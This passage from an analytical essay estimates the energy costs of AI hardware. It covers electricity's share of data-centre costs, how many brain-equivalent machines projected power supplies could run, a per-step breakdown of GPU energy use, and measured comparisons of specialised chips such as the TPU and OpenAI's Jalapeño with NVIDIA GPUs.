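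Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA), which advises governments on energy, allow a rough estimate of total investment. The agency expects a further $4 trillion of investment linked to data centres by 2030, according to Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* (2026). This covers chips, other electronics, buildings, and energy equipment such as transformers and gas turbines. Over the same period, the agency expects data centres' electricity use to rise from about 485 to 1,000 terawatt-hours (billion kilowatt-hours) a year. The increase equals a constant draw of 59 gigawatts, so the investment comes to about $68 billion per added gigawatt of average draw.

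Some of that money will replace old equipment or pay for sites that open after 2030, so the table also shows the result if only half of it goes into the added capacity. The calculations spread the investment over five years and assume that electricity costs 10 cents per kilowatt-hour and that power makes up 40 per cent of operating expenses, which is NVIDIA's figure.

| Yearly cost of one gigawatt of average draw | All investment counted | Half counted |
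|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and energy equipment | $13.6 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Electricity | $0.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Other operating expenses | $1.3 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Electricity's share of the total | 6 per cent | 10 per cent |

Buildings last much longer than five years, so spreading their cost over their full life would raise electricity's share. Including interest on the borrowed money would lower it. At 20 cents per kilowatt-hour, the share would be 11 to 18 per cent.

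Cannell's older figures for a human-level AI agent drawing 1 kilowatt lead to a similar result. He put power and cooling at $2,000 a year. That is 40 per cent of the roughly $5,000 a year it would cost to rent the hardware, with power included, on a low-cost rental market. The GPUs that companies use would cost at least $20,000 a year to rent, so power and cooling would be at most 10 per cent. Someone objected that $2,000 a year is very little for a machine that can do a person's job, and Cannell agreed that energy is probably not a tight limit on the cost of early human-level AI. He expects energy's share of the cost to grow, though, because most of the rental price covers the chip's loss of value as better ones come out, and chips will keep their value for longer if they improve more slowly.

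If electricity is 6 to 10 per cent of the cost of AI, a chip that needed a tenth of the power, at the same price and speed, would make AI only 5 to 9 per cent cheaper. That saving alone is a weak reason to develop such a chip, but a company whose site has a fixed power supply could also do more computation with the same power.

### The odds of a human equivalent for $25 an hour

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave a 16 per cent chance that by 2043 AI could do the work of a person for a total cost of less than $25 an hour, assuming that researchers had already found the necessary algorithms and a way for AI to learn faster than people do. They put the chances of those two advances at 60 and 40 per cent respectively.

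The 16 per cent follows fairly directly from their other estimates. They put the hardware of 2023 about five orders of magnitude behind the brain in cost and energy, and expected it to improve by no more than about two orders within 15 years. To close the remaining gap, software would have to need only a thousandth of the 10²⁰ to 10²¹ FLOP/s that they attribute to the brain. They thought it 80 per cent likely that the software would need an amount of computation within four orders of magnitude of the brain's, in either direction. A bell curve with that spread on a logarithmic scale gives a 17 per cent chance of at least a thousandfold saving.

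The result therefore depends mostly on the estimate for the brain. If the same curve is centred on Carlsmith's 10¹⁵ FLOP/s and nothing else changes, the chance rises to about 80 per cent. The reasons for doubting the higher estimate for the brain, such as Christiano's argument from self-driving cars, also count equally against the 16 per cent figure.

The cost of hardware today can be set beside the $25. NVIDIA's plan for a 100-megawatt site allows 2,500 watts per Rubin GPU, so a gigawatt supplies 400,000 of them. At the yearly costs in the table above, one GPU costs about $2.60 to $4.50 an hour, of which 25 cents is electricity. At Rubin's peak speed, the computing of one brain would then cost:

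| Estimate for the brain | Rubin GPUs needed | Total cost per hour |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁵ FLOP/s | 0.06 | $0.15 to $0.26 |
| 10¹⁷ FLOP/s | 5.7 | $15 to $26 |
| 10²⁰ FLOP/s | 5,700 | $15,000 to $26,000 |

Even the top of Carlsmith's range is already roughly at the $25 mark if many users share the memory. Real programs run below peak speed, which might double these costs.

The cost of running an AI agent can also be estimated from its output. Suppose an agent writes 100 tokens per second at 3 joules each, the level at which a model only just matches human speech in energy per word. It then draws 300 watts, a sixth of a Rubin's power, and its hardware and electricity cost between 40 and 80 cents an hour. An agent that uses a very large model or keeps rereading long documents could cost ten times as much, which is still well under $25 an hour. Customers pay more because the price must also cover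 training, staff and profit. On running costs alone, AI labour is already cheap by the hour. Whether it meets the forecast depends on how much of a person's work the agent does in an hour, and Allyn-Feuer and Sanders require AI to do nearly all kinds of valuable work, including work that needs a robot body.

### How many brain equivalents the world can power

Cannell accepts that electricity for one machine is cheap, but argues that energy limits how many machines there can be. He wrote that the world produces less than 5 terawatts of power, so if each machine drew 20 kilowatts, there could be at most 250 million of them, leaving no power for anything else. The world generated 32,402 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2025, according to Hindustan Times' *IEA says solar could beat coal by 2035* (2026). That averages 3.7 terawatts, enough for 185 million such machines.

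Data centres will get only a small part of this. The IEA's *World Energy Outlook* of November 2026 forecasts that they will use 1,000 terawatt-hours in 2030, in a scenario based on governments' stated policies. An earlier special report, summarised in the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, gives 950 terawatt-hours, around 3 per cent of the world's electricity demand. Either figure leads to nearly the same result. Spread over the 8,760 hours in a year, 1,000 terawatt-hours is an average of 114 gigawatts.

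The next table divides that power by the draw of one brain equivalent, meaning enough hardware to do one brain's computing, with its cooling.

| Power per brain equivalent | Energy gap | Number per gigawatt | Number on 114 GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 W | 1 | 50 million | 5.7 billion |
| 100 W | 5 | 10 million | 1.1 billion |
| 1 kW | 50 | 1 million | 114 million |
| 20 kW | 1,000 | 50,000 | 5.7 million |
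| 200 kW | 10,000 | 5,000 | 570,000 |

For comparison, eight billion human brains draw 160 gigawatts. If machines need 50 times as much power as a brain for the same computation, the electricity used by all data centres in 2030 could run the equivalent of a workforce smaller than a large country's, though the machines could work around the clock. If they need 10,000 times as much, that electricity could run only the equivalent of a city's workforce. The minimum-wage argument does not cover this difference, because it only compares the cost of one machine with the pay of one person.

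These numbers are upper limits, since data centres also store files, run websites and train models. AI sites will use an extra 350 terawatt-hours a year by the end of the decade, according to TRT Haber's *Uluslararası Enerji Ajansı uyardı*, a Turkish report on the new outlook. The special report projects that their use will triple between 2025 and 2030. Together, these figures imply that AI sites will use about 525 terawatt-hours in 2030, roughly half of the total, so halving the last column gives a rough figure for AI alone.

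The number of separate minds could be far smaller still. According to the Asianet Newsable report, the agency tracks 93 sites built specially for AI, with a capacity of 17 gigawatts in September 2026 and about 50 gigawatts when complete. Fifty gigawatts would power 20 million Rubins, which at peak speed would match the arithmetic of 350 million brains at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s each. But their memory could hold at most about 98,000 different sets of weights at 59 terabytes each, the low end of Olin-Ammentorp's estimate for the brain, so the other minds would have to be copies of these.

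### Chips and grid connections as limits

Cannell made his argument about the world's power supply as part of a reply to Byrnes, who had written that the world would run out of GPUs long before it ran out of electricity for them, and that chips are much harder to make than the solar panels to power them. Cannell agreed about the GPUs. By his figures, NVIDIA then made only a few hundred thousand high-end ones a year. Supply has grown a great deal since. Epoch AI counts 20 million AI chips up to the end of 2025, which would draw about 20 gigawatts at full load.

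The IEA says that shortages of memory chips, advanced chip packaging and power equipment now hold back data centre construction, as do slow grid connections. It expects the shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need to last until at least the end of 2027. The problem with power is getting enough of it to a particular place soon enough. The data centres planned in Texas, Northern Virginia, Denmark and Finland would need far more power than the local grids can supply at their peak, and the IEA doesn't expect companies to build them all.

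Some American developers are bypassing the grid by generating their own electricity from gas on site. A data centre's load varies and generators sometimes fail, so the IEA calculates that a reliable supply needs 30 to 70 per cent more generating capacity than the data centre's demand. Gas turbines are also scarce. This power is likely to cost more than the cheap grid electricity that Byrnes assumed. At a gap of 5 or 50, the extra cost per machine would still be trivial, but waiting for turbines or a grid connection could delay the whole site.

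More efficient AI has not reduced demand for power so far. The IEA finds that the energy used for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, yet the electricity use of AI-focused data centres rose by 50 per cent in 2025. If both figures are taken at face value, the amount of AI work, measured in tasks of fixed difficulty, grew about 15-fold. The number of active users only tripled, so most of the growth must have come from heavier use per person and from training. Video generation, long reasoning and agents can use hundreds or thousands of times as much energy per request as a short text answer. A more efficient chip would probably increase the work done at the same sites before it reduced their electricity bills.

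### Robots and other battery-powered machines

The price of electricity is almost irrelevant for a machine that runs on a battery, because the machine has to carry its energy with it. A kilowatt-hour costs about 10 cents, but the computer and the motors have to share the battery's limited charge. Cannell therefore considers efficiency extremely important for robots, and thinks the need for it partly explains why robotics has lagged behind other AI.

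A robot with a 1-kilowatt-hour battery could run a 20-watt computer for 50 hours if it never moved. A 100-watt computer would drain the battery in 10 hours, a single 1,800-watt Rubin in 33 minutes, and Byrnes's 20-kilowatt machine, which costs only $2 an hour to power in a data centre, in 3 minutes. All of that energy also turns into heat, which the robot has to get rid of without a data centre's cooling equipment. Smaller devices are even more limited. A phone battery holds around 15 watt-hours, so a chip as efficient as the brain, doing a whole brain's work, would empty it in 45 minutes.

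Vehicles can spare more power for a computer. An electric car that uses 15 kilowatts on the motorway would lose about 6 per cent of its range to a 1-kilowatt computer. A taxi company might accept that loss if the computer saved a driver's wages.

A robot's own computer also serves only that robot and can't save energy by batching, so the relevant energy gap is closer to the large gap for a single mind than to the small gap per operation. A robot could send the demanding computation to a data centre over a radio link and keep only a small chip for balance and reflexes. That works in a warehouse with good reception, where a short delay does no harm, but less well for a machine that has to catch a falling object or operate underground.

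## Where does the energy in a GPU go, and what can specialisation save?

To produce a token, a GPU moves each weight it uses from a memory chip mounted beside the GPU, across the GPU to a shared cache, and then to a small memory inside one of its cores, where a matrix unit uses the weight. A specialised chip can use less energy on one of these steps or skip it, so the possible saving depends on how much energy the GPU uses on each step.

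### Energy per step

*Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors* (Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) estimates that a 16-bit operation uses about 0.15 picojoules (pJ, trillionths of a joule), sending one bit across a chip uses 0.6 pJ, and reading one bit from off-chip memory uses about 5 pJ. Reading a 16-bit number from off-chip memory therefore uses about 80 pJ, more than 500 times the energy of one operation on it.

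Newer values come from Antepara and colleagues, who ran small test programs to measure how much energy the parts of NVIDIA's GPUs use. *TokenJoule* (Karfakis, Yao and colleagues, 2026) uses their results for the A100, a GPU from 2020, and predicts the energy of real language-model runs well, with average errors of 3 to 7 per cent. *From Tokens to Watt-hours* (Vartziotis, Kosteli and colleagues, 2026) uses their results for the H100. The table also includes older estimates for on-chip memory from *Domain-Specific Hardware Accelerators* (Dally, Turakhia and Han, 2020).

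| Step | Older estimate | A100 | H100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit operation in a matrix unit | 0.15 pJ | 0.70 pJ | 0.52 pJ |
| 16-bit operation in an ordinary arithmetic unit | – | 13 pJ | – |
| One bit from a small memory near the arithmetic | 0.05 pJ | 1.6 pJ | – |
| One bit across the chip | 0.6 pJ | – | – |
| One bit from a large on-chip memory or cache | 0.7 pJ | 4.7 pJ | – |
| One bit from off-chip memory | 5 pJ | 13.1 pJ | 11.7 pJ |
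| One bit to another chip | 1 to 10 pJ | 8 pJ | – |

The measured operations use three to five times as much energy as the older estimate, probably because the measurements include moving the numbers to the circuit. An H100 that draws 700 watts and performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second uses 0.71 pJ per operation in total, so 0.15 pJ can't be all the energy an operation takes.

For off-chip memory, the difference comes mostly from the GPU. Of the A100's 13.1 pJ per bit, the memory chip uses only 4.6 pJ, which is close to the older figure, and the GPU's side uses the other 8.5 pJ. Much of the GPU's share goes into moving data across the chip. *Energy Efficiency and AI Hardware* (Dally, 2023) puts the energy needed to move a bit along a wire at about 0.1 pJ per millimetre, so a 48-millimetre round trip across a large GPU takes about 4.8 pJ. An addition takes about 0.001 pJ per bit,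 as much as moving the bit a hundredth of a millimetre.

On the H100, fetching one 16-bit weight takes 187 pJ, and the multiplication and addition that use it take 1 pJ. If the chip uses the weight only once, nearly all the energy goes into fetching it.

### The cost of an instruction

Because a GPU is programmable, it also has to fetch each instruction, decode it and collect the numbers it applies to. In another talk, *Hardware for Deep Learning* (2023), NVIDIA's chief scientist, Dally, puts this overhead at about 30 pJ per instruction, using figures for an old manufacturing process. A single multiply-add takes 1.5 pJ, so handling the instruction uses 20 times as much energy as the arithmetic. An instruction that does more arithmetic spreads the same 30 pJ over more work.

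| Instruction | Operations | Energy of the arithmetic | Overhead, as Dally gives it | Overhead as a share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HFMA: one 16-bit multiply-add | 2 | 1.5 pJ | 2,000% | 95% |
| HDP4A: four multiply-adds in one | 8 | 6 pJ | 500% | 83% |
| HMMA: multiplies 4 × 4 grids of 16-bit numbers | 128 | 110 pJ | 22% | 21% |
| IMMA: multiplies 8 × 8 grids of 8-bit integers | 1,024 | 160 pJ | 16% | 16% |

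Dally's first two percentages compare the overhead with the arithmetic, while the last two seem to be shares of the total. HMMA's overhead is 27 per cent of the arithmetic, the figure in *Hardware Specialization* (2025), a lecture from Stanford's parallel computing course, CS149.

By Dally's figures, counting the overhead, an operation takes 14 times as much energy in a single multiply-add as in the matrix instruction HMMA. Measurements on the A100 give a similar ratio, with an operation taking about 18 times as much energy in an ordinary unit as in a matrix unit.

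GPUs with matrix units already save most of the energy that a specialised chip could save on control. Dally and colleagues estimated in 2020 that arithmetic takes 77 per cent of the energy of a GPU's 16-bit matrix instruction (HMMA) and 87 per cent of the energy of its 8-bit one (IMMA). A dedicated chip such as Google's TPU could therefore save at most 23 per cent on 16-bit matrix multiplication and 13 per cent on 8-bit. NVIDIA benefits from this conclusion, but the table above gives nearly the same result. The H100's matrix units multiply 16 × 16 grids, performing 8,192 operations at a time instead of 128, so the overhead should now be even smaller.

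Much larger savings are possible where a GPU lacks the right instruction. For comparing DNA sequences, Dally and colleagues found a specialised chip about 64 times as efficient as a GPU. They calculate that adding one instruction for the central step would make the GPU as efficient as the specialised chip. The savings of 100 to 1,000 times that people often quote for specialised chips are relative to CPUs and, according to a Stanford CS149 lecture, apply only to work without floating-point arithmetic. The lecture's rule of thumb for neural networks is that a GPU is 10 times as efficient as a CPU and a TPU is 20 times as efficient as a CPU, so a TPU is only twice as efficient as a GPU.

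### How much a large matrix multiplication leaves to save

Liu, Mo and colleagues (2026), in *Joule is FLOP*, measured the energy of one large multiplication on a B200, a newer NVIDIA GPU with two dies (separate pieces of silicon) in one package. The matrices had 8,192 rows and columns of 8-bit numbers. This is a favourable case for a GPU, because it can use each number thousands of times. With the standard software, moving data took 17.9 per cent of the energy:

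| Data movement | Share of total energy |
|---|---|
| Reading the shared cache | 8.0% |
| Reading off-chip memory | 3.8% |
| Moving data between the two dies | 3.1% |
| Receiving data at the cores | 3.0% |

A specialised chip that eliminated all of this movement, as well as the 13 to 23 per cent instruction overhead, would use 29 to 37 per cent less energy, making it 1.4 to 1.6 times as efficient as the GPU. No real chip could eliminate all the movement, because data has to reach the arithmetic circuits. For large multiplications, which make up most of training and of reading long prompts, most of any larger advantage would therefore have to come from different number formats, lower voltage or better manufacturing.

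Better software can make some of the same savings on the GPU itself. Liu and colleagues rearranged the calculation so that each core reused its inputs more and each die mostly read from its own memory. This cut data movement to 12.6 per cent and total energy by 5.5 per cent. The chip was running at its power limit, so using less energy also let it run faster. Across 60 matrix shapes taken from real language models, their program was on average 5 per cent faster than the best routine in NVIDIA's library.

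### Why memory comes to dominate specialised chips

Once specialisation removes the overhead of instructions, memory uses most of the remaining energy because the arithmetic needs so little. The DNA chip is an extreme case. One step of the comparison takes 81,000 pJ on an Intel CPU and 3.1 pJ on the specialised chip, a 26,000-fold reduction. Storing a 4-bit result takes 2.8 of those 3.1 pJ and the arithmetic takes 0.3, so more efficient arithmetic could save at most another 10 per cent.

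Dally and colleagues give the split for three of their designs. Two are parts of the DNA chip, and the third, EIE, runs neural networks with most of their weights removed.

| Design | Memory's share of chip area | Memory's share of power |
|---|---|---|
| DNA chip, sequence comparison | 79.5% | 76.4% |
| DNA chip, search for likely matches | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| EIE, neural networks | 93.1% | 59.7% |

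Memory also limits speed. Existing DNA software spent most of its time searching for likely matches, which requires constant reading from memory. Specialised hardware would have made that software only 4 to 5 times as fast. The designers therefore changed the method to do far less searching and 560 times as many comparisons, which the chip performs very efficiently. This made the process more than 200 times as fast. Designers of AI chips are less free to change the method, because AI developers choose the models and keep changing them.

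### Fewer bits and lower voltage

Halving the length of a number halves the energy needed to move it and cuts the energy needed to multiply it to roughly a quarter. In the figures Dally uses, a 32-bit integer multiplication takes 3.1 pJ and an 8-bit one takes 0.2 pJ. Shorter numbers also contributed the largest share of GPUs' gains in the decade to 2023.

Accuracy limits how few bits a chip can use for each number. When NVIDIA researchers stored a small language model in ordinary 4-bit numbers on a test chip, its score on a reading test fell by 80 points. They then gave each group of 64 numbers its own scale factor, so that a group of small numbers could use the full 4-bit range, and the loss shrank to 0.7 points. Recent GPUs also use scale factors for small groups of numbers, so the technique gives specialised chips no lasting advantage. Specialised chips could still adopt more unusual formats,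 such as storing the logarithm of each number. This turns multiplication into addition and lowers the worst rounding error of a 4-bit number from 33 to 9 per cent, but makes addition harder.

In whole systems, the saving is smaller than the arithmetic suggests. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, compared models with 16-bit weights to versions with 8-bit weights. The 8-bit versions used about a quarter less GPU energy, with no measurable change in test scores.

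The energy needed to switch a circuit also grows with the square of the voltage. Lowering the voltage from 0.7 to 0.5 volts halves the energy but makes the circuit slower. At 0.46 volts, NVIDIA's test chip did 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule, about five times Rubin's figure. However, the chip had no off-chip memory, and half of its inputs were zeros. It also ran at 152 megahertz at that voltage instead of 1,760, so an operator would need more than eleven times as many chips to do the same work as at full speed. Electricity makes up only 6 to 10 per cent of the cost of AI by the estimate in the previous section, so buying that many more chips to save power makes little sense at present prices.

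### Memory closer to the arithmetic

On an A100, reading a bit from the small memory inside a core takes an eighth of the energy of reading it from off-chip memory. Designers can enlarge the on-chip memory so that more data stays nearby. *Prefill vs. Decode Bottlenecks* (2025), a study of on-chip memory size, finds that a larger memory shortens the wait for data but significantly raises static energy, which the chip uses whether or not it is working. Some companies keep all the weights in on-chip memory, but then one model needs many chips.

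Another option is to stack the memory chips on top of the processor, which shortens the distance data has to travel. Karfakis and colleagues simulated 726 such designs, starting from the A100 and lowering its power limit from 400 to 250 watts because stacked chips are harder to cool. The best design generated tokens 1.85 times as fast as the A100 when it kept the same logic circuits, and 2.06 times as fast when it used newer ones. The corresponding figures for training were 1.17 and 1.47. The best design for generating tokens had no shared cache, because reading the stacked memory was efficient enough without one.

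Placing memory closer to the processor reduces the energy needed for each reading, but reading the weights less often can save more. In another simulation, the same team compared the A100's memory with a type mounted further away, which needed 1.4 times as much energy per bit but held over three times as much data. When each user received more than 20 tokens per second, the nearer memory gave 12 to 15 per cent more tokens per joule. At lower speeds, the larger memory gave up to 2.3 times as many tokens per joule, because it had room for more users at once and each reading of the weights served more of them.

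### Fixed schedules instead of caches

A cache keeps copies of recently used data in case the program needs it again. The hardware has to check for a copy each time, and it sometimes discards data just before the program needs it. But a neural network performs the same steps in the same order for every token, so a compiler can plan in advance where each number should be and when.

The TPU builds such a plan into its circuit with a grid of arithmetic cells, known as a systolic array. Each cell holds one weight. An input enters at the edge and passes from cell to cell. Each cell multiplies the input by its weight and adds the product to a sum that also moves through the grid. The chip reads the input from memory once and uses it in a whole row of cells, with no instruction for each step. Other designs lay out several layers of a network across the chip, so results flow from one layer to the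 next without returning to memory.

The B200 spent 8 per cent of its energy on its shared cache, which gives an idea of how much a fixed schedule can save in large multiplications. Xu and colleagues point out that, because users send requests of different lengths, a chip with a fixed schedule must either pad them all to the longest length, which wastes computation, or switch between several programs prepared in advance.

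### Skipping zeros and removing unused circuits

Multiplying by zero is wasted work. The simplest remedy is zero gating, which holds the multiplier's inputs still when one of them is zero, so that its transistors don't switch. This saves energy but no time. GPUs already make a similar saving, since an A100 uses 0.37 pJ for an operation on zeros instead of 0.70 pJ.

A chip can save more energy by storing only the weights that aren't zero, because it then has less to fetch. EIE did this for networks in which only 10 to 30 per cent of the weights remained, and with further compression the weights took a thirtieth of their original space. But the chip must also record where each remaining weight belongs. In EIE, the memory for these positions took about 20 per cent of the area and power. NVIDIA's GPUs use a more regular pattern, in which two of every four weights are zero, so recording the positions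 takes little space. That limits the saving to a factor of two, and developers have to train or adjust the model to fit the pattern.

GPUs also spend energy on zeros added as padding. A matrix unit works on blocks of a fixed size, so when there are too few user requests to fill a block, the software fills the rest with zeros. Karfakis and colleagues found that an A100 generating tokens for very small batches performed up to 64 times as many operations as the model needed. The padding took up to 20.5 per cent of the energy, excluding static power. A chip with narrower arithmetic units could save most of that energy.

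Removing circuits that AI doesn't use, such as those for graphics or 64-bit arithmetic, mainly saves silicon. An idle circuit doesn't switch, so it uses little energy apart from leakage, the small current that flows through transistors even when they are off. Ho and colleagues estimate that the part of an H100 devoted to 16-bit arithmetic has about ten times as many transistors as the multipliers alone would need. This doesn't imply a tenfold energy saving, because a specialised chip also needs many of the other transistors for memory and control, and most transistors don't switch at every step.

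### A worked example: one token at batch 1 and batch 64

With these energies, one can put numbers into the batching formula. In Olin-Ammentorp's form, the energy per token at batch size b is

E(b) = (mb + k) / b

where k is the energy for one pass through the weights and m what each request adds. Take a model with 70 billion 16-bit weights, all of them in use for every token, on H100s:

k = 70 × 10⁹ weights × 16 bits × 11.68 pJ = 13.1 J

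m = 70 × 10⁹ weights × 2 operations × 0.52 pJ = 0.073 J

A token takes 13.2 joules at batch 1 and 0.073 + 13.1/64 = 0.28 joules at batch 64, a 47-fold reduction. Reading the weights still accounts for nearly three quarters of the energy at batch 64, and its share falls to half only at batch 180.

Yang and Armour measured a model of this size on a server with eight H100s, sending it one request at a time. It used 33 joules per token, two and a half times the calculated figure. The server drew 3,200 watts, so each token must have taken about 10.3 milliseconds. At full speed, the eight memories could deliver all the weights in 5.2 milliseconds. Reading the weights at full speed would therefore account for only about half the time, and the GPUs kept drawing power for the rest. The 20 joules above the calculated figure amount to 240 watts per GPU. Leakage, clock signals, padding and traffic between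 the GPUs could all contribute. *The Illusion of Power Capping in LLM Decode* (2026) describes a similar pattern in tests of the H200, where the GPU often sat idle between steps while the host computer started the next one.

Under heavy load, the calculation is even further off. Yang and Armour compared single requests with a fully loaded server for seven model settings, and full load cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.6 on average and 18.5 at most. Even with the largest saving, the 70-billion-weight model would still use 1.8 joules per token, far above 0.28. The key-value cache, which requests don't share, explains part of the difference. This model's cache takes about 0.33 megabytes per token of text, so 10,000 tokens of text add 0.31 joules to m. Reading 64 such caches takes longer than reading the weights, so each pass lasts about 2.5 times as long, and the GPUs draw their constant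 power throughout.

| What the calculation includes | Batch 1 | Batch 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and arithmetic | 13.2 J | 0.28 J |
| Also the unexplained 20 J per pass | 33 J | 0.59 J |
| Also a 10,000-token cache for each request | 33 J | 0.9 J |
| Also the longer passes | 33 J | 1.4 J |
| Measured by Yang and Armour | 33 J | At least 1.8 J (full load, batch size not fixed) |

The formula gets the direction right, but k and m aren't constants. In *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads*, Vellaisamy, Lam and colleagues (2026) give another example, with a small model that wrote only 10 tokens per request. A batch of 16 cut the energy per token by a factor of 6.3 when the prompt had 512 tokens, but by only 1.17 when it had about 4,000. With the longer prompts, most of the energy went on processing the prompts, which takes a lot of arithmetic for each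 request.

At two tokens per word, serving a single user at 33 joules per token takes 66 joules per word, eleven times what a person's brain uses per word in conversation.

### What this means for a single brain-like mind

A mind whose weights nobody else uses always runs at batch 1, as a model does when it serves a single user. In the calculation for batch 1, arithmetic takes 0.6 per cent of the energy. A chip with perfectly efficient arithmetic and no instruction overhead would therefore save almost nothing, whereas halving the bits per weight would save nearly half the energy.

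Cannell's estimate that such a mind would draw 15,000 times the brain's power also looks too low, because he assumed that memory access takes 3 pJ per bit. At the 11.68 pJ measured for the H100, the same hundred passes per second through 10¹⁵ bits would draw 1.2 megawatts, 58,000 times as much as a brain.

Moving the weights next to the arithmetic would save far more energy than any other change. At 0.05 pJ per bit, the older estimate for a small local memory, the same hundred passes would draw 5 kilowatts, or 250 times the brain's power. But Dally and colleagues give this memory's area as 0.013 square micrometres per bit, so 10¹⁵ bits would cover 13 square metres of silicon, the area of nearly 16,000 A100 chips. All of it would leak current, and signals would still have to travel between chips. A stand-alone brain-like mind therefore needs much denser memory that is also close to the arithmetic.

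Such a mind could still batch some of its own work. When it reads a document, it can process thousands of tokens in one pass through the weights, and it could follow several lines of thought at once. But a thought that depends on an earlier one can't start until that one is finished, and it then needs a separate pass.

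## How much do specialised chips save in measured comparisons with GPUs?

By the estimates in the previous section, a specialised chip could save at most about a third of the energy a current GPU uses on large matrix multiplications. In measurements of real chips, GPUs use from 1.5 to more than 100 times as much energy as specialised chips. The ratio depends mainly on which GPU is the baseline and how fast each user gets an answer.

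### The first TPU

Google began using its first TPU in 2015, for inference only, and reported that it was 30 to 80 times as energy-efficient as the CPUs and GPUs of the day. According to Peake's *AI Chip Architectures*, John Hennessy and David Patterson, two pioneers of processor design, used the TPU as their example in a 2018 lecture and said it had 29 times the throughput of a CPU on neural networks and 80 times the energy efficiency.

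The TPU had a matrix unit and used 8-bit integers, while the GPUs of the time had no matrix units and mostly worked with 32-bit numbers. NVIDIA later added both features to its own chips. By Dally's figures, an operation takes 15.8 pJ when done as a single 16-bit multiply-add, including instruction overhead, and 0.19 pJ when done as part of an 8-bit matrix instruction. This 85-fold difference is as large as the TPU's advantage over a CPU. The figures leave out memory, but they help explain why a TPU is only twice as efficient as a GPU by the Stanford lecture's rule of thumb.

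### OpenAI's Jalapeño

Jalapeño is OpenAI's first chip, developed with Broadcom to run language models. It can't train them, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*. It is quite general within inference. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026), in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, reject the common description of it as a chip for OpenAI's models alone, and mention that OpenAI showed them the video game Doom running on it.

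OpenAI published the first results on 25 August 2026, in *Jalapeño’s first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026). The company used InferenceX, a public benchmark run by the research firm SemiAnalysis, with requests of about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. It tested GPT-OSS (120 billion weights), DeepSeek R1 (670 billion) and Kimi K2.5 (one trillion). The baselines were NVIDIA's GB200 and GB300 systems, which connect 72 Blackwell or Blackwell Ultra GPUs in one rack.

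| Model | Baseline | Jalapeño, tokens per second per kW | Baseline, tokens per second per kW | Ratio | Joules per output token, Jalapeño and baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS | GB200 | 85,448 | 44,960 | 1.9 | 0.11 and 0.20 |
| DeepSeek R1 | GB300 | 19,641 | 11,781 | 1.7 | 0.46 and 0.76 |
| Kimi K2.5 | GB300 | 18,195 | 11,862 | 1.5 | 0.49 and 0.76 |

The throughput figures include both input and output tokens, so the last column includes the energy for the eight input tokens that go with each output token. At two tokens per word, DeepSeek R1 on Jalapeño uses 0.9 joules per word, compared with about 6 for a person in conversation.

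OpenAI divided the throughput by each chip's power rating, which is 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for GB200 and 1,400 for GB300. Jalapeño actually drew 550 watts or less in these tests. The GPUs may also have drawn less than their ratings, so using measured power could move the ratios either way. Shan and colleagues estimate that a complete Jalapeño system, which needs more power than its chips alone, draws roughly 160 kilowatts for 128 chips. That is 1,250 watts per chip, which would raise the 0.9 joules per word to 1.6. They still found Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios when they counted all the power a site draws. On OpenAI's figures, though, one GB300 is faster than one Jalapeño on the two larger models, producing 20 to 30 per cent more tokens.

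#### The same two chips, 1.7 times or 104 times

The ratios in the table compare the chips at their highest throughput, when they serve large batches and each user waits longest. Jalapeño's lead is much larger at higher response speeds. GB300 could run DeepSeek R1 at up to 169 tokens per second for each user, but at that speed its throughput was only 118 tokens per second per kilowatt, 1 per cent of its peak. Jalapeño's throughput at the same speed was 12,258 tokens per second per kilowatt, which is 62 per cent of its peak and 104 times GB300's throughput.

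The GB300 result works out to eight or nine GPUs serving one user, while the Jalapeño chips were serving many. There is no ratio above 169 tokens per second because that is GB300's limit in this mode, while Jalapeño can reach 700. For Kimi K2.5, Jalapeño's lead grows from a factor of 1.5 at peak throughput to 56 at GB300's fastest speed. Shan and colleagues put it at more than 9 at 100 tokens per second.

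GB300 would do better with multi-token prediction, which OpenAI left out of the published comparison. In this technique, a small draft model (or an added part of the main one) guesses the next few tokens, and the main model checks them all in one pass through its weights. If the guesses are right, one reading of the weights produces several tokens. Companies that run NVIDIA's systems commonly use it. When GB300 uses it, Jalapeño's lead at peak throughput shrinks to about 1.5 times, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip*. If that figure is for DeepSeek R1, the technique raised GB300's peak by only about a tenth. It should help much more at high speeds, where few users share each reading of the weights, so the 104-fold lead would shrink most.

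Jalapeño did not yet use the technique. Shan and colleagues say it generally cuts the cost per token by a factor of three to five, so Jalapeño has room to improve too.

#### The missing comparison with Vera Rubin

Shan and colleagues call the comparison with Blackwell incomplete and somewhat unfair because OpenAI published no results against Vera Rubin, the NVIDIA system built around the Rubin GPU. Rubin and OpenAI's Jalapeño chip both use HBM4, a newer and faster memory than GB300 has, and Rubin was starting to reach customers while OpenAI had only engineering samples of Jalapeño.

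They therefore made their own comparison, using results that NVIDIA and the cloud company CoreWeave had published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin used multi-token prediction. The two produced nearly the same number of tokens per dollar. But Rubin's software was still immature, and NVIDIA already promises far larger gains on other workloads in *Up to 30x More Work Per Watt*.

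Peak speeds allow a cleaner comparison of the circuits. A revised version of Jalapeño, with one main die rated at 700 watts, does 13.4 petaFLOP/s on 4-bit numbers. One of Rubin's two dies, which is similar in size and made with the same manufacturing process, does 17.5 petaFLOP/s for 900 to 1,150 watts. Jalapeño therefore does 19 trillion operations per joule and Rubin 15 to 19 trillion. In pure arithmetic, the specialised chip is at most about a quarter more efficient, close to the 13 to 23 per cent that Dally and colleagues estimated for removing the instruction overhead. Carlsmith's central estimate for the brain is 2.6 times Jalapeño's operations per joule, the same ratio as for Rubin with 4-bit numbers.

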